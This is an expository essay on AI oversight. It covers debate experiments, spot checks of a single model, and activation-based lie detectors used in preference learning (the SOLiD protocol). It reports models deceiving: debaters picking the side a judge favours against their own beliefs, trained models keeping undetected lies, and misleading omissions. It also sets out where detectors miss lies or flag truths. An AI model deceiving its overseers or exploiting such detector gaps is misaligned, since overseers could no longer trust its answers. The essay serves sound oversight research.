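A judge could benefit from debate even without proof if dishonest advocates argued less well than honest ones. Khan and colleagues found that debaters won more often when they had the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. Part of the advantage may come from how developers train the models. Debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, and the researchers had to revise the debaters' instructions to keep them arguing. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work with models more willing to deceive.

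When a question has a correct answer, the side defending it also has better evidence, so results from debates on such questions do not isolate the effect of dishonesty. In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues used moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, where the facts favor neither side. They asked four models each question five times, and also in reworded form, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

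Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Yet when another model compared two arguments by the same debater, it rated the argument against the debater's belief higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. The judge, also a language model, may have found the dishonest arguments less persuasive because it shared many of the debaters' opinions and favored those positions whichever debater argued for them.

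Before some debates, the experimenters told a model that the judge held views opposed to its own and let it choose a side. Models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to favor, so they often argued against their own beliefs to try to win, even though this made them somewhat less persuasive on average.

### Checks on a single model

Zhang and colleagues consider a person who questions one model and checks parts of its answer. Suppose the model claims that a conference schedule meets 20 requirements when the schedule actually breaks one. Checking one requirement at random has a 5% chance of finding the fault, and 20 such checks, each chosen at random from all 20 requirements, miss it 36% of the time. More checks catch more false claims, but they also give a tired reviewer more chances to reject a true one. If 1% of checks wrongly report a fault, 20 checks reject a correct schedule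 18% of the time.

Lie detectors for language models usually examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In one method tested in *Did you lie?* (2026), the experimenters ask the model whether it lied in its last message and examine its activations as it answers yes or no. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) questions whether the same internal process occurs every time a model deceives. If not, a detector that works on some lies may fail on others.

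Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used such a detector to train models. In preference learning, a labeler compares pairs of answers and a *reward model* learns to predict the labeler's choices. The main model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A labeler who cannot recognise lies may therefore reward them.

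The SOLiD protocol starts with a detector trained on answers known to be truthful or deceptive. The detector then examines new pairs, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. An expensive labeler who can recognise lies scores the answers the detector flags, and a cheap labeler scores the rest. The experimenters simulated both labelers. An unflagged lie beat the truthful answer 73% of the time, while a flagged lie beat it 12% of the time.

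The scores behind these choices were 2 for an unflagged lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a flagged lie. If every lie were equally likely to be flagged, lying would score less on average than telling the truth once the detection rate passed one third. Yet even with a detection rate of 99% during labelling, 34% of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) were deceptive and unflagged after training, compared with 14% from a model with 405 billion.

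At detection rates of 90% or more, the 70-billion-parameter model ended up with roughly 10 to 20% undetected deception. Larger models did reliably better than smaller ones only when the detection rate was at least 80%. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute part of the remaining deception to each model's starting point, because training kept the model close to an earlier version of itself. Models whose earlier version deceived more also deceived more at the end.

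A detection rate measured before training can therefore overstate how much a detector catches afterwards. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the trained models at a setting meant to catch 99.9% of lies. If 14% of all answers were undetected deceptions, the detector must have caught less than 86% of the deceptive ones. Some of the gap may be measurement error, since GPT-4o labelled which answers were deceptive and its labels matched people's 86% of the time. It also labelled some omissions as deception. In one example, a model has information that an activist's personal data has leaked but doesn't mention it when she asks how her protest is going. Such an answer can mislead without being a lie in the sense of the bridge case.

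### When the detector flags the truth

In the basic model of the bridge case, the clerk never flags a true claim. Hollinsworth and colleagues' detectors came close to this only when trained on the same kind of data they later checked.

| Data used to train the detector | Model checked | Detection rate | Truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the task | Larger than 1 billion parameters | 90% | below 3% |
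| Different set of questions | Qwen family | 90% | over 30% |
| Different set of questions | 8 billion parameters | 99% | up to about 50% |
| Other authors' answers, instead of the model's own | Llama, 8 billion parameters | high settings | over 50% |

False flags did little harm to training. A less resource-intensive version of the protocol, which rejects every flagged answer, produced about as much honesty as the original, even when the detector flagged up to half of the truthful answers. A model can still learn from the remaining examples when many good ones are rejected, but a judge deciding a single case has no other examples to make up for a false flag.

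Suppose both engineers always argue their own side, and a detector that catches 90% of lies examines both. If it flags only one, the judge rules against him. Otherwise she tosses a coin. If the detector never flags a true claim, she errs in 5% of cases. If it flags 3% of true claims, she errs in 6.5% of cases, and if it flags 30%, she errs in 20%. In the last case, the detector flags both engineers 27% of the time, which leaves the judge as uncertain as if it had flagged neither. These figures assume that the two flags are independent.

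### The missing combination

*Caught in the Act* (2025) comes close to applying a lie detector to an advocate. It tests for deception in persuasive arguments for one option of a multiple-choice question. But there is no opponent, and the experimenters screen the arguments for mentions of the other options, which rules out rebuttal.

These separate results cannot be combined to predict what would happen in a debate with a lie detector. In most debate experiments, the experimenters assign the sides, so a debater given the wrong answer has to defend it, and adding a detector could not deter it from doing so. In the bridge case, that deterrence is what made detection and provable rebuttal complements. SOLiD lets a model change its behavior in response to a detector, but the model faces no opponent who contradicts it.

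A detector's value in a debate also depends on whether it catches the lies that the opponent fails to refute. Khan and colleagues' honest debaters often missed the quotation that would have exposed a false claim. It is unknown whether a detector that reads activations would have caught any of those lies, because nobody has tested both safeguards on the same set of lies.

A detector that reads activations works only on models whose activations the operator can read. In a debate between models from two companies, it might cover only one. None of these experiments flags the lies of one debater while leaving the other unchecked, so they give no evidence on whether the judge would trust the checked debater's unflagged claims more, or on how honest the unchecked debater would be.
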